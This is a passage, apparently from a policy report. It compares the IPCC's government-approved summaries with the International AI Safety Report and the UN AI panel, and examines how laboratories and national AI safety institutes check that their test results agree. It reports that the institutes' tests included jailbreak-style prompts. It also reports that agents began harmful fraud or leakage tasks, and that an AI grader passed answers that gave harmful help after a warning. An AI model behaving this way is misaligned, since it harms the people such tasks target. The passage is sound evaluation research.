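These cases show that governments shape the emphasis of a summary, but not that they make summaries less accurate overall. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of the Fifth Assessment's summaries and found that approval made them longer, mostly by adding detail, examples and caveats. The study is useful evidence, although one co-author, Chris Field, had helped lead that assessment and had an interest in defending it.

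Authors know which subjects will cause trouble and may write cautiously from the start. Comparing drafts cannot measure this caution, because sentences that nobody proposed don't appear in any draft.

In return for these compromises, the IPCC gets governments' endorsement of the result. Another IPCC factsheet (2024) describes endorsement as the basis of a report's authority. Summaries also circulate much more widely than the full reports. According to *The Politics of Approval*, their sentences and figures appear in ministers' speeches, media coverage and UN documents.

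Acceptance sometimes has practical results. At the Dubai climate conference in 2023, nearly 200 governments, including Saudi Arabia's, agreed to a text stating that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. Those figures came from the IPCC, and governments had approved them line by line a few months earlier, so no delegation could easily dispute them.

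But governments do not always support a report politically after approving its summary. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to let a UN conference in Poland "welcome" the report and wanted only to "note" it. They had accepted the summary's wording but did not want to suggest that they would act on it.

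A similar session on AI would be harder. If the summary said that a named American or Chinese model could automate AI research, delegates from that country could hold up the sentence. Climate summaries rarely single out one country's firm, and governments still argue over them all night.

### The Seventh Assessment stalls

Since 2024 governments have been unable to agree on when the next three working group reports should appear. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of progress on climate change every five years, and the next one ends at a conference in November 2028. Some governments want all three reports ready in time for it. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later.

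Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the standoff sets out both sides' arguments. Countries that favour a slower schedule point out that poorer governments have few people to review several long drafts at once, and that researchers in developing countries need more time to publish work for the authors to cite. The other side replies that the schedule is no tighter than the Fifth Assessment's, and that a report published after the stocktake would be much less useful. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction but that some of the points about inclusion were legitimate.

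In every earlier assessment, governments settled the timetable within two years of starting. This time they still haven't settled it after more than three. Their sixth attempt, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, ended without a decision on the timetable or on future funding. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes the four remaining options for the timetable. Two would finish all the reports by October 2028, and the other two would run into 2029. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa talks describes the outcome as leaving the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis".

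The IPCC's budget was already under significant pressure by March 2026 because President Trump had ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies that January, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). American scientists can still take part as authors, but the US government, long one of the IPCC's main funders, no longer helps pay for it.

Governments met again online in early December and agreed a partial budget for 2027. Without it, the secretariat could not have paid for author meetings or its own daily work. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet connections and power cuts would make it hard for them to take part. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief, for its *Q&A* (2026) on the budget deal, that fewer than ten did. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading", according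 to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

Governments will discuss the timetable again in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that they needed to decide by the end of 2026 for the reports to be ready for the stocktake, so those who want a slower timetable may get much of what they want because of the delay.

The dispute is about when the reports come out, not whether people are warming the planet. Governments that can no longer credibly dispute the finding can still delay it until it is too late to matter. A few governments can do this because of the consensus rule, which also makes an approved summary so hard to disown.

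### Two reports on AI

Governments have commissioned two assessments of AI that people often compare with the IPCC. The older one is the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It was commissioned by the countries that attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates appeared in late 2025 because the authors thought a year was too long to wait between editions.

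The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how well safeguards work. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the experts had full discretion over the content. The government advisers can comment but cannot remove a sentence. When Ireland's representative thought the interim version was too negative, the objection was published as a short dissent.

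The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a wider remit, which includes AI's benefits and its effects on jobs, human rights and children, but excludes military uses. The UN chose 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

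The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, China and European countries voted in favour (Euronews, 2026). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, alleging close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The panel includes two Chinese scientists and, despite their government's vote, two Americans.

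The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. It reports holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. The panel plans to consult outside experts more widely after this report, whereas IPCC reports go through two rounds of outside review before publication.

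| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Scientists chosen by an elected Bureau, mostly from government nominees | Independent experts led by a chair | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The panel's members |
| Time between reports | Five to seven years | About a year | A year, with shorter briefs in between |
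| What governments accept | The summary's findings | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the three obliges a government to act, but a government that approves an IPCC summary has agreed that its contents are true. When the UN panel's report came out, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). It would be fairer to say this of governments and climate change. The 117 governments that voted for the panel agreed to its membership before it had written anything, and any of them can still reject its findings.

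Speed has clear advantages in this field. According to the panel's report, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. An IPCC-style report would still have been at the drafting stage. But three months was not long enough to build some of the IPCC's safeguards. The executive summary gives no confidence levels for its claims, and readers cannot tell whether "likely" means 60% or 95%. In February, Britain's delegate had urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

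The two AI reports are also not fully independent of each other. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report for some of its most important statements, including that the public depends largely on developers' goodwill for assurance that AI is safe. Both reports may well be right, but their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

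### Should one report be fast and the other slow?

Before the UN panel existed, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argued that no single body could produce everything governments needed from an assessment of AI. The paper was published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and drew on a July 2024 workshop. Involving many governments makes a report more widely acceptable, but also vaguer and slower to produce. Relying on peer-reviewed papers makes it more rigorous, but the newest information about AI is often in company files or unreviewed papers.

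They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a slow one, modeled on the IPCC, which governments would help write and which would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. Independent scientists would write a fast one every year, covering only the risks of the most advanced systems. Governments might approve its list of questions but not the answers. The UN could ask for the fast report as an input to its own, as it did informally with the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change.

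The International AI Safety Report is more or less the fast half of this proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute still provides its secretariat, and it lacks the permanent international host that Pouget and colleagues wanted. They saw drawbacks in three of the possible hosts they considered. The OECD and the network of national AI institutes had few members outside the richer countries, and the International Science Council had less reliable funding.

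The slow half does not exist, and the UN has instead set up a panel of scientists who write quickly and whose text no government approves. The Carnegie paper had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The panel's first report does cover a great many subjects, but the panel has some legitimacy because its members come from every region and most countries voted to appoint them.

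There are good reasons to doubt that an intergovernmental report on AI would have worked. The Carnegie paper conceded that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, that similar bodies had not matched its influence, and that the IPCC itself was becoming more politicised. The Seventh Assessment has since made that last concern look more serious. An intergovernmental report on AI would need the agreement of the United States, which voted against even an expert panel, and of China, where most of the other leading developers are based. Either could delay the report until the models it described were obsolete.

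Two reports can also contradict each other, which lets a government quote whichever suits it. This is a drawback, but governments already choose among experts, and a single report with little content would not stop them. The greater risk may be that governments praise the fast report but treat its findings as somebody else's opinion.

A slow report could still be useful for questions that change slowly. Governments might agree over several years on what "automating AI research" means, what kinds of evidence count and how to express uncertainty. The fast report could then apply those terms to the latest evidence. This would be less than the IPCC does, but the experts would have terms that governments had already accepted.

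A government could not learn from either report whether a model released last week has crossed the threshold, because an assessment needs published research, and for a new model there may be little except the developer's own account. The UN panel points out that companies set their own thresholds and that nobody outside the company is required to verify the results. Climate scientists, by contrast, can check one another's temperature records because thousands of weather stations and several satellites have measured the same planet.

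## How do laboratories in different countries show that their results agree?

Scientists can compare temperature records from different countries because the thermometers agree closely enough. Laboratories usually check this with an interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories measure the same object and see whether their results agree within their stated uncertainties. The IAEA runs such comparisons with the laboratories that analyse its samples.

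Three arrangements go further by having countries accept each other's test results. They cover physical measurements, chemical safety and the security of computer products. A joint AI test by several national institutes would be more like these than like an aircraft certificate or an IPCC report.

### Recognising one another's measurements

A factory checks its scales against a reference weight, which a calibration laboratory has checked against a more accurate one, and so on up to the country's national measurement institute. A foreign customer may still want to know whether that institute's kilogram matches their own country's. The International Committee for Weights and Measures set up a mutual recognition arrangement on 14 October 1999 to settle such questions, according to its *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016). The institutes' directors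 sign the arrangement with their governments' approval and agree to recognise one another's published measurement capabilities.

*Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), explains how an institute earns this recognition. The institute first states what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. Its evidence comes mainly from key comparisons, which expert committees choose to test the main techniques in each field. Experts from the institute's own region review the claim first, followed by experts from other regions. If they all approve, BIPM adds the claim to a public database. The institute also needs a quality system that covers all its claims, and its regional organisation reviews that system in full at least every five years.

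The database had more than 25,000 of these claims and over 1,700 comparisons when BIPM's *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* came out. Many claims therefore have no comparison of their own, so reviewers have to judge whether a good result in one measurement is evidence of skill in a related one.

### How large a difference counts as disagreement?

No two laboratories get exactly the same number, so they need a rule for deciding when a difference matters. A common one is this agreement score:

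E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, the margins within which each laboratory expects the true value to lie about 95% of the time. Two laboratories are unlikely to be wrong by their full margins in opposite directions, so margins of 3 and 4 combine to 5 rather than 7.

An absolute value of E above 1 signals disagreement. If both laboratories have judged their errors correctly, and the errors are independent, a score this high will occur by chance about one time in 20. But nine laboratories form 36 pairs, so one or two scores slightly above 1 would be normal.

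### Comparing kilograms

Until 2019 the kilogram was the mass of one metal cylinder. It is now defined by the Planck constant, a fixed number in physics, so any institute with good enough equipment can make its own kilogram. The institutes have compared their kilograms three times since then.

*Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 round, in which ten institutes took part. To join, an institute needed an uncertainty below 200 micrograms, a peer-reviewed paper on its experiment with a detailed account of the possible errors, and some evidence that its results were repeatable. Seven institutes balanced a weight against an electromagnetic force. The other three used a sphere of very pure silicon and worked out its mass from its volume and the spacing of its atoms.

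Each institute measured one or two of its own 1 kg weights and sent them to BIPM, which compared them with one another and with its own reference weights. A weight can gain or lose mass on the way, so the institutes checked theirs before and after the trip. Fifteen of the 18 had changed by no more than 10 micrograms, and BIPM corrected for half of each change. The organisers discarded one of China's two weights because the difference between China's and BIPM's values for it was about 195 micrograms away from the difference for the other.

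The table compares the Canadian and German institutes because both claim small uncertainties. It gives their results in micrograms above or below a common reference. The first two rows come from BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2019* and *CCM.M-K8.2021*, and the last from weights the institutes sent in 2024, one each.

| Year | Canada | Germany | Gap | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | +15 ± 18 | −21 ± 21 | 36 | 1.3 |
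| 2021 | +19 ± 17 | −31 ± 24 | 50 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | +11 ± 24 | −16 ± 27 | 27 | 0.7 |

For 2021, before rounding, the calculation is:

E = (19.0 + 31.1) / √(16.7² + 24.3²) = 50.1 / 29.5 ≈ 1.7

The gap was only one part in 20 million, but it was larger than the two laboratories' stated uncertainties could easily explain. The simple formula somewhat overstates the first two scores, because both laboratories' results helped set the reference value. Correcting for this would still leave the 2021 score above 1.

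In 2024 the two institutes narrowly agreed. Germany also sent a silicon sphere, and comparing it with the same Canadian weight gives a score of about 1.1. Averaging each institute's two results brings the score back below 1.

The score shows that two laboratories disagree but not which is wrong. The German institute later found that it had been underestimating the oxygen on the surface of its silicon spheres. Correcting this error added about 14 micrograms to their mass. Stock and colleagues report that the error had affected the 2019 and 2021 results in a similar way. The error would explain a little over a quarter of the 2021 gap.

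A low score can also be misleading. In 2021 the French institute's result was 63 micrograms from the reference value, further than Canada's or Germany's, but it counted as consistent because the institute had stated an uncertainty of 216 micrograms. An institute could always appear consistent by stating a large enough uncertainty. Publishing the stated uncertainties probably discourages this, because customers who need an accurate calibration can look for an institute with a smaller one.

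Laboratories can also agree because they share an error. Taiwan's institute took part in 2024 with a silicon sphere, but it measured only the sphere's surface layer and relied on German measurements for the rest. Agreement between the Taiwanese and German results is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between results from a silicon sphere and an electromagnetic balance.

In 2017, an expert committee saw that the institutes' measurements of the Planck constant were inconsistent. It decided that the institutes should base their calibrations on a shared "consensus value", which they update after each comparison, until enough of the experiments agree. Customers can therefore get the same kilogram everywhere while the laboratories look for their mistakes.

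### Accepting another country's chemical tests

Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a new solvent in Europe and the United States. Each government will want to know whether the solvent is poisonous. Without an agreement, the company might have to repeat its tests for each government, as drug companies did before the ICH. Around 1,000 new chemicals reach the market every year, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

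According to *Mutual Acceptance of Data*, the OECD's council decided in 1981 that members must accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories follow the OECD's test guidelines and the principles of good laboratory practice. The guidelines describe how to carry out each kind of test, and the principles cover how a laboratory plans, records and reports its work. Governments monitor whether their laboratories comply, and a 1989 act provides a framework for recognising one another's monitoring. Seven countries outside the OECD have also joined.

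A government must accept the test "for assessment purposes", in the words of OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. It cannot demand a repeat just because the laboratory was abroad, but it can still ban the solvent based on the results. This is a stronger promise than drug regulators make through the ICH, whose guidelines let them ask for a further trial in their own population.

Unlike the laboratories in the kilogram comparisons, a chemical laboratory only has to show that it followed the agreed procedure, not that another laboratory got the same answer. This is cheaper when there are thousands of substances to test. But if the guideline leaves something out, every laboratory that follows it will miss the same thing.

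The OECD's 2019 report on savings estimated that its work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. The OECD's website credits all of this to Mutual Acceptance of Data, but the report gives it as the total for the wider programme. An earlier OECD report, *Cutting Costs in Chemicals Management*, put the savings at about €150 million. The OECD may be overestimating the value of its own work, but running one test instead of several clearly saves a good deal.

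A new kind of substance can require new test methods. Nanomaterials, which consist of extremely small particles, may behave differently from ordinary chemicals, so the OECD organised tests of particular nanomaterials to find out which guidelines needed changing. In 2013 it adopted a recommendation that brought much of the data on nanomaterials into the system, but it expected the full savings only as it adapted its guidance.

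### Security certificates for software

The closest precedent in software is the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. A government buying a firewall cannot easily inspect its inner workings, so it looks for a certificate.

*SoK* (Patel, 2026), written by a former evaluator, describes how a company gets a security certificate for a product. The company states in a document which parts of the product it wants evaluated and what security it claims for them. It then chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. The evaluators set up the product from the company's own manual, run the tests and search for known weaknesses. For example, if the company claims that its product supports twelve encryption methods, they try each one and may find that only nine are supported. A national authority reviews the laboratory's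 work and issues the certificate. The process takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement then recognise the certificate. There were 36 members by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, but only some issue certificates, while the rest accept them.

Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7. The level describes how thoroughly evaluators examined the product, not how secure it is. *sec-certs* (2023) analysed tens of thousands of certification documents by computer and noted critical flaws in products with high levels, including some that let attackers recover secret encryption keys. It also found that products meeting certain security requirements tended to have fewer and less severe flaws. Certification may therefore improve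 security, although careful companies might just be more likely to meet those requirements.

### Why governments recognised less after 2014

Members used to recognise one another's certificates up to EAL4, as the evaluation laboratory atsec (2012) explained. The current arrangement, ratified on 8 September 2014, is narrower. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, it covers certificates up to EAL2, and others only if the product strictly follows a collaborative protection profile. Governments, companies and laboratories write these profiles together, and each one lists the security requirements for one type of product, such as network equipment.

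The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) gave the official reason: to make results repeatable and comparable. All the members supported the shared profiles, but two objected to the EAL2 limit. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) argued more bluntly that the committee had failed to set a high enough common standard, and that some countries had apparently stopped trusting others' certificates at the higher levels. atsec sells evaluations, so it had a commercial interest in the rules, but the committee would have had little reason to cut recognition by two levels if it had been satisfied with its members' work.

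Deeper evaluations are harder to compare because they depend more on the evaluator. A laboratory can follow written steps to check which encryption methods a firewall supports, but nobody can write steps for finding an unknown flaw, so that result depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel gives the example of a certified device for entering bank card PINs, which researchers defeated with a small hole and a paperclip. The shared profiles make results easier to compare within one type of product, but governments gave up some depth to achieve this. AI institutes may face the same choice, because an expert's open-ended search for dangerous abilities is harder to repeat than a fixed set of questions.

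### When the product changes

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the company releases a security update, customers can install it and run a version the certificate doesn't cover, or keep the certified version with a vulnerability that attackers know about.

The scheme's answer is called assurance continuity. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out three routes:

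- **Maintenance** is for minor changes. The company explains in writing why the change does not weaken the product's security, and if the authority agrees, it adds the new version to the certificate.
- **Re-evaluation** is for major changes. A laboratory tests the product again, reusing earlier results where it can, and the authority issues a new certificate.
- **Re-assessment** is for a product that has stayed the same while attacks have improved. Evaluators test it against the newer attacks.

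Maintenance doesn't cover attacks discovered since the original certificate, so a recently maintained product may still be vulnerable to them. Since June 2019 the scheme has moved certificates to an archive after five years. The Swedish authority, FMV (2025), was using a newer version of the rules from February 2024, which still offers maintenance and re-evaluation.

These routes help a company that updates its product once or twice a year. They help much less if it releases a new version every week, because customers will be using a newer version long before the evaluation ends. According to Patel, maintenance is still slower than the updates it is supposed to cover. One option is to certify the company's development process and test occasional versions, but no scheme has a workable method for this yet.

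Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, though it still recognises those issued by other countries. Its cyber security centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and that few British companies wanted it. However, the EU and the United States committed in August 2025 to negotiate a new mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, was still urging them that June to put a first part into practice.

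Products that contain machine learning are harder still to certify. A conventional requirement is a list that evaluators can work through, such as the encryption methods a product must support. Patel points out that a trained model has no such list of behaviours, that its version changes whenever the developer retrains it, and that people usually discover its failures rather than specify them in advance. It is not yet clear what a security requirement for such a component should contain.

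### What had to be in place first

Before accepting foreign results, each arrangement needed some way to deal with four things.

| | Measurement institutes | OECD chemical tests | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable object | Weights that each institute checks before and after travel | A particular chemical | One version in one configuration |
| Agreed procedure | Different methods allowed, after peer review | OECD test guidelines | A common evaluation method, with shared profiles for some products |
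| Stated uncertainty | Required for every result | Not a separate condition | None, since a product passes or fails |
| Checks on the tester | Repeated comparisons and a full quality review at least every five years | Government monitoring | Accreditation, and a national authority's review of each evaluation |

A strict procedure can partly make up for not stating uncertainty. The measurement institutes can use quite different equipment because the agreement score shows whether their results conflict. Chemical laboratories and security evaluators have no such score, so governments have to make them work in the same way. At the higher assurance levels, where evaluators had more freedom, governments withdrew their recognition.

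An AI model could be more stable than a metal weight, because its files can be copied exactly. But institutes often test a model through the developer's online service, and the developer can change the version or settings at any time. Two institutes that test the model a week apart might then get different results because the developer changed the version or settings between the tests.

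## What happened when national AI institutes tested the same models?

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran their first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download the model's files, so Meta couldn't change it between one institute's test and the next. By January 2026, members of the Network had run two larger exercises, Britain and the United States had tested two unreleased models together, and South Korea and Singapore had run a test of their own. The institutes learned a good deal about testing, but none of this work produced a joint government statement on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

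### Three institutes and a school maths test

The pilot used public question sets on which good models already scored almost perfectly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explained that the institutes wanted to practise working together and did not expect to learn much about Llama.

One set, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. The three scores still differed by more than five percentage points, and Singapore's was the lowest at 89.9%.

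The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs picked out the final answer in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, although the model was no better at maths.

| Institute | GSM8K (maths) | SQuAD 2.0 (reading) |
|---|---|---|
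| Singapore | 96.2, at first 89.9 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The institutes' scores on SQuAD 2.0 continued to differ. In this test, the model answers questions about short passages, including some questions that the passage does not answer. The British and Singaporean institutes gave the model basic instructions. The American institute had it reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The institutes were therefore measuring somewhat different things, since the American score reflected how well the model reads with much more help.

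The agreement score that measurement institutes use for kilograms gives these values for the British and American results:

GSM8K: E = (96.4 − 94.8) / √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.0

SQuAD 2.0: E = (82.7 − 73.3) / √(0.4² + 0.3²) ≈ 19

Both scores are above 1, which signals disagreement. But the formula uses 95% margins, and the institutes did not state what their ± figures meant. If they are standard errors, the 95% margins are about twice as wide and the scores fall to about 1.0 and 9.6. Standard errors seem more likely, because GSM8K's usual test set has 1,319 questions, and the standard error of a 94.8% score on that many questions is √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1319), or about 0.6 percentage points. The institutes' GSM8K results were therefore probably on the border between agreement and disagreement.

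This comparison is still weaker than one between kilograms. The two institutes' errors were not independent because both used the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. The real disagreement may therefore be larger than the score suggests. The ± figures also seem to cover only chance variation in which questions were in the test, not errors in the testers' own programs. Singapore's 6.3-point correction was about ten times the British margin.

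The institutes had varied their instructions on purpose, so the high score on SQuAD does not show that anyone made a mistake. They sensibly reported how the model's performance changed with the amount of tuning instead of picking one number.

The institutes found the GSM8K problem because their results disagreed. If all three programs had marked the same correct answers wrong, the results would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look for a fault. The institutes also discussed registering their methods before a test, which would at least stop a tester from adjusting them until the results agree.

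### Britain and America test two unreleased models

Also in late 2024, the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. These tests included software and AI development, so they came closer to measuring whether a model could automate AI research than any of the Network's exercises did.

The institutes called their work "separate but complementary tests", and each used its own tasks. The table combines results from two reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best other" is the highest score among the models the institutes used for comparison.

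| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes got opposite results on hacking for both models. The American institute found Claude slightly behind the best other model, while the British institute found it ahead. The American institute found o1 ahead of the best other model, and the British institute found it behind. Some of this could be chance, since a gap of 2.5 points on 40 challenges is a single challenge. Because the institutes used different tasks, their results can neither contradict nor confirm each other.

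The scores also changed between the two reports. The December report compared o1 with the upgraded Claude and the same three models that the November report had compared Claude with. In November none of these four scored above 36% on the British hacking tasks, but in December the best of them scored 46%. On the American AI development test, the best score among the four fell from 57% to 49%. The institutes did not explain these changes in their summaries. They may have altered the tools and prompts, or left one of the four out of some tests. A government with a 50% threshold on the American test could have concluded in November that at least one of the four had crossed it, and in December that none had.

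The institutes called their findings preliminary. They had little time, and the version of o1 they received had trouble using software tools, so they adjusted their programs to help it recover from errors. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put the British methods and results on AI development in separate chapters. They did not combine the two institutes' scores or compare them with a threshold for automating AI research.

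### Ten languages and one laboratory

During the pilot, the American institute had also found that Llama did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, focused mainly on language. The Network presented it in Paris in February 2025.

The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. Their questions, up to about 700 in each language, covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and then people who knew the language did.

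*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reported that the human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. It did not identify which model received which score. The AI grader disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The AI grader accepted the model's answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human grader rejected it because the answer went on to explain what the test would need.

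People in different countries could also reach different verdicts for good reasons. The Canadian team pointed out that one copyright question made no sense under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's poems had been out of copyright there since 2016.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with slightly different computing setups. In a separate cybersecurity strand, the British institute ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, and on a set of 13,000 questions from France, with ten attempts at each. Other members then studied the records.

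The institutes agreed on prompts and software for the cybersecurity tests in advance, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) notes that this saved a lot of time compared with the pilot. But when one laboratory does nearly all the measuring, nobody finds out whether a second would have got the same answer. The Network's members warned against taking the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release.

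### Agents and faulty test machines

The Network's third exercise tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The members published the results on 17 July 2025, in time for a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part, but the American institute did not. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), states that test results and model capabilities "are not the primary focus".

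Singapore led tests of two agents on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. Humans and two AI graders judged the same work. One AI grader disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks on average, with a range of 15% to 36% across languages. The other disagreed on about 28%, with a range of 23% to 41%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

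A low rate of harmful behaviour did not always mean an agent was careful. In Farsi, the agents often began a harmful task but failed to finish it because they could not operate the translated tools. The Canadian team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

Britain led the cybersecurity tests, working with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They gave two open models, labelled E and F, ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles. Every institute began with the same settings to check that the set-ups matched, then varied factors such as the computing budget, the instructions or the tools. Most of these changes made little difference. Doubling the budget, for example, produced almost no extra successes, though the institutes cautioned that stronger models might make better use of it.

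The choice of puzzles mattered far more. Model E solved about two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode, one of the two puzzle collections, but only about a tenth on the harder one, Cybench. Results also varied between attempts at the same puzzle. On 45 of Intercode's 79 puzzles, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so two institutes that each gave it one attempt per puzzle could easily have got different scores by chance.

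Faults in the test setup may have caused some failures. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test machines, such as missing files or unreachable websites, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. These percentages do not show how many failures the faults caused, because the agents could still have solved the affected puzzles in other ways. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Such faults make a model look less capable than it is. For a government that wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, underestimating its capability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

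The report also contradicts itself on one of its main results. The detailed analysis shows that Model E did worse when the testers turned up the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F was largely unaffected. The list of key findings reverses the two models, and UK AISI repeated that version in its summary. The mistake is small, but it got through even though dozens of people from nine institutes worked on the report.

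### Who ran the tests?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reviewed the published records of the Network's three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models themselves. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented run in any of the three. For the agent tests, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and graded the Kiswahili answers, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring tools. A joint report that names nine or ten institutes can therefore give the false impression that all of them obtained the same result.

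The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Running large models is expensive, and dividing the work is reasonable when the aim is to improve methods. But Kenyan staff checked only part of the work, so a Kenyan official who accepted the results would mostly be relying on Singapore's measurements. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute belongs to the Network.

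### South Korea and Singapore get different answers

The best test of whether two institutes can reproduce each other's results came from outside the Network's joint exercises. South Korea and Singapore designed 11 office and customer service scenarios, such as processing a refund, to see whether agents could do routine work without leaking private data. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with the same three models on its own systems, for a total of 660 runs. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives these results:

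| Model | Fully correct and safe, Singapore | Fully correct and safe, Korea | Safety conditions met, Singapore | Safety conditions met, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.4% | 8.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| B | 13.6% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| C | 2.1% | 0% | 63.5% | 59.6% |

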